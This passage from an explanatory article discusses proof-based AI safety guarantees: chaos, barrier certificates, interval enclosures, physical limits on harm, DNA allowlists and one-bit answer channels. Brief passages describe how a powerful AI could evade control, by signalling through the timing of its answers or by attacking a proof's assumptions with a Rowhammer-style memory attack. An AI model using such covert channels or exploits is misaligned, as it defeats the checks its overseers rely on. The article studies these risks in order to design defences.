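| Training the controller to be cautious | Its caution carries over to new situations | No forecast of particular events |

A cautious controller can respond to a storm that its designers never foresaw. Chaos is therefore a bigger problem for a proof that depends on long forecasts than for some alternatives.

The alternatives have a weakness too, since most of them do not produce a number. A year of testing cannot show that the ten-year risk is below 1%, and nobody can calculate how well caution will carry over. Dalrymple and colleagues say that if no model is accurate enough to ensure that an AI meets a specification, then presumably nothing can ensure it. That is a good reply to someone who wants the same guarantee without a model, but Hatfield-Dodds would settle for lower risk without a guarantee. His own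 method also needs a model, since listing threats requires some idea of how the world works, but an informal model may be enough for choosing precautions.

### Proofs that do not simulate

Omohundro, one of Dalrymple's co-authors, replies that simulating a system is only one way to prove things about it. His example is a weight on a spring. If m is the mass, k the stiffness of the spring, x the distance from the resting point and v the speed, the total energy is

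E = ½mv² + ½kx².

Without friction or outside pushes, E never changes. The first term cannot be negative, so x can never exceed √(2E/k) in either direction.

Suppose someone pulls the weight 10 cm to one side and lets go. If the model's stiffness is wrong by 1%, its timing is wrong by 0.5%, and after 100 swings it predicts that the weight is on the wrong side. But the weight still never goes more than 10 cm to either side. Friction would only shrink the swings, though an outside push could move the weight past 10 cm.

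A spring is not chaotic, but similar proofs work for chaotic systems. Lorenz's three equations for a heated fluid describe a state with three coordinates, x, y and z. Let V be the squared distance from the point (0, 0, 38):

V = x² + y² + (z − 38)².

With the usual constants, the equations imply that

rate of change of V = −20x² − 2y² − (16/3)z² + (608/3)z.

Only the last term can be positive, and the others outweigh it whenever V is above about 1,540. A state that starts within 40 units of the point (V ≤ 1,600) therefore stays within 40 units forever. If harm means that x exceeds 50, the proof rules out harm permanently, even though nobody can forecast x far ahead.

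Version 1.1 of Dalrymple's plan for ARIA lists several types of proof that work this way. One is the barrier certificate, a function that starts below some threshold, cannot rise past it, and is above it in every harmful state. V is a simple example. Finding such a function can be very hard, but checking one is much easier. In Ammann's version 2.0, AI systems search for the function and a small, trusted program checks the result.

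### When an enclosure becomes too wide

The region within 40 units is an enclosure, a set guaranteed to contain the true state. It is wider than necessary, so the proof cannot rule out an x of 30 even though the settled system does not reach it. In simulations, x usually settles within about 20 units of zero.

The simplest enclosures are intervals, and Omohundro shows how they can become too wide. If x lies between 0 and 1, then x − x is always 0. But a program that treats the two x's as separate unknowns calculates the extremes as 0 − 1 and 1 − 0, and gets a range from −1 to 1.

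Small excesses like this can multiply. Suppose a system's possible states form a square that turns by 45 degrees at each step, and a program always stores them as an upright box. Each step tilts the previous box, and the new upright box has to be 1.41 times as wide to contain it. After 10 steps the box is 32 times too wide, and after 20 steps about 1,000 times, although the true set of states has not grown.

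Omohundro suggests tracking how the variables are related or splitting the range into pieces. With ten equal pieces, the range for x − x shrinks to between −0.1 and 0.1. In a chaotic system, splitting soon takes a lot of computation. If the spread of possible states doubles every two days, keeping the pieces equally small takes about 33,000 times as many pieces after 30 days. If the spread doubles that fast in each of ten independent directions, it takes more than 10^45 times as many.

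Omohundro expects AI theorem provers to find much tighter bounds. They may well remove the excess width that comes from crude methods, but they cannot make valid bounds narrower than the range of outcomes that are actually possible. For example, if next month could bring either a drought or a flood, the bounds must include both.

### Which harms have such limits?

Enclosures work best when harm requires something physical that is in limited supply, such as energy or water. A 100-watt heater can warm a tonne of water by at most about 2°C a day, whatever its software does. If the water must not warm by more than 10°C, the heater is safe for almost five days even without cooling.

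Few comparable limits exist for fraud, persuasion or leaked secrets, because a short message can do enormous damage with very little energy. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that even perfect knowledge of physics would not be enough to determine whether a molecule is toxic, because toxicity also depends on facts about human cells.

Engineers can sometimes bound the probability of harm by restricting what the AI may do. Hatfield-Dodds objects that proving DNA sequences safe for humans would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Omohundro answers, in a comment on Ammann's post, that a DNA-making machine could refuse every sequence that is not on an approved list. Engineers would then need to prove that the machine obeys the list, rather than prove how each sequence affects the human body. A biosafety board would still have to decide which sequences belong on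 the list.

Ammann suggests limiting information in a similar way. If the AI may give an answer only with a proof that no other answer is correct, its only choice is whether to answer, which conveys at most one bit. One commenter proposed also limiting the total number of bits people receive. The commenter noted, however, that nobody knows a safe number and that the AI might also send signals through the timing of its answers. Ammann's method excludes most ordinary conversation, where many answers are acceptable.

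A powerful AI might also attack the assumptions behind a limit. Omohundro gives the example of Rowhammer, an attack in which a program reads certain memory cells so often that nearby bits flip. A proof that assumes perfectly reliable memory would not account for this attack. Omohundro is less worried about unknown physics, because current theories cover energies up to about 100 billion electronvolts, while chemical bonds involve less than ten electronvolts. He wants proofs to model the layers between physics and software, such as the electrical behaviour of memory chips.

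### Keeping to predictable problems

Version 1.1 of the ARIA plan dealt with chaos partly through its criteria for early applications. Problems should be "predictable in principle", meaning "not swamped by sensitivity to initial conditions", and scientists should already understand them well and be able to measure them in enough detail. The plan's list of possible applications still included weather and epidemics, but it focused especially on comparing interventions, which often requires probabilities rather than a forecast of each event.

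Ammann took a similar view in 2025, describing the approach as best suited to well-understood domains "not dominated by chaotic dynamics". These domains can include human behaviour where individual differences average out. If a million households vary independently in how much power they use, and each typically differs from the average by 100%, their total typically varies by only 0.1%. The averaging fails if the households stop varying independently, as when they all switch on the kettle at half-time in the same football match.

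This restriction excludes much of what general-purpose AI is used for and many of the ways it could cause harm. Ammann does not consider the approach promising for chatbots, or well suited to problems that depend on what particular people do. Hatfield-Dodds complains that advocates talk about closed, well-understood domains when asked whether guarantees are feasible, but about the dangers of advanced AI when explaining why guarantees matter. Ammann answers that many narrow applications could together cover a wide area, and that protecting power grids, water supplies and software would leave a dangerous AI with fewer ways to do damage.

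Version 1.1 suggested that countries might agree to use the most powerful AI only with guarantees if this preserved more than 5% of its economic value and the research took less than 15 years. By that standard, guarantees that covered only narrow applications could have been enough. Version 2.0 describes timely international agreement as less likely and sets the goal of making society more resilient instead. Without an agreement, people could still use the same AI elsewhere without guarantees.

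Version 2.0 no longer lists predictability as a criterion. For models of the climate, epidemics and the economy, it suggests that verifiers may have to check "consistency" instead of "correctness". A consistent model can still be wrong about the world, so this check does not bound the probability of harm.

The programme turned to cybersecurity mainly because ARIA wanted results sooner, not because of chaos. Software does avoid much of the problem, though, because a program's rules are written down. Dalrymple's leading idea in late 2025 was a formally verified firewall to protect the internet connections of power grids and water systems. In the reservoir town, it could help keep an intruder from opening the gates, and proving that it worked would not require forecasting the rain. But it would not stop the town's own controller from misjudging a storm.
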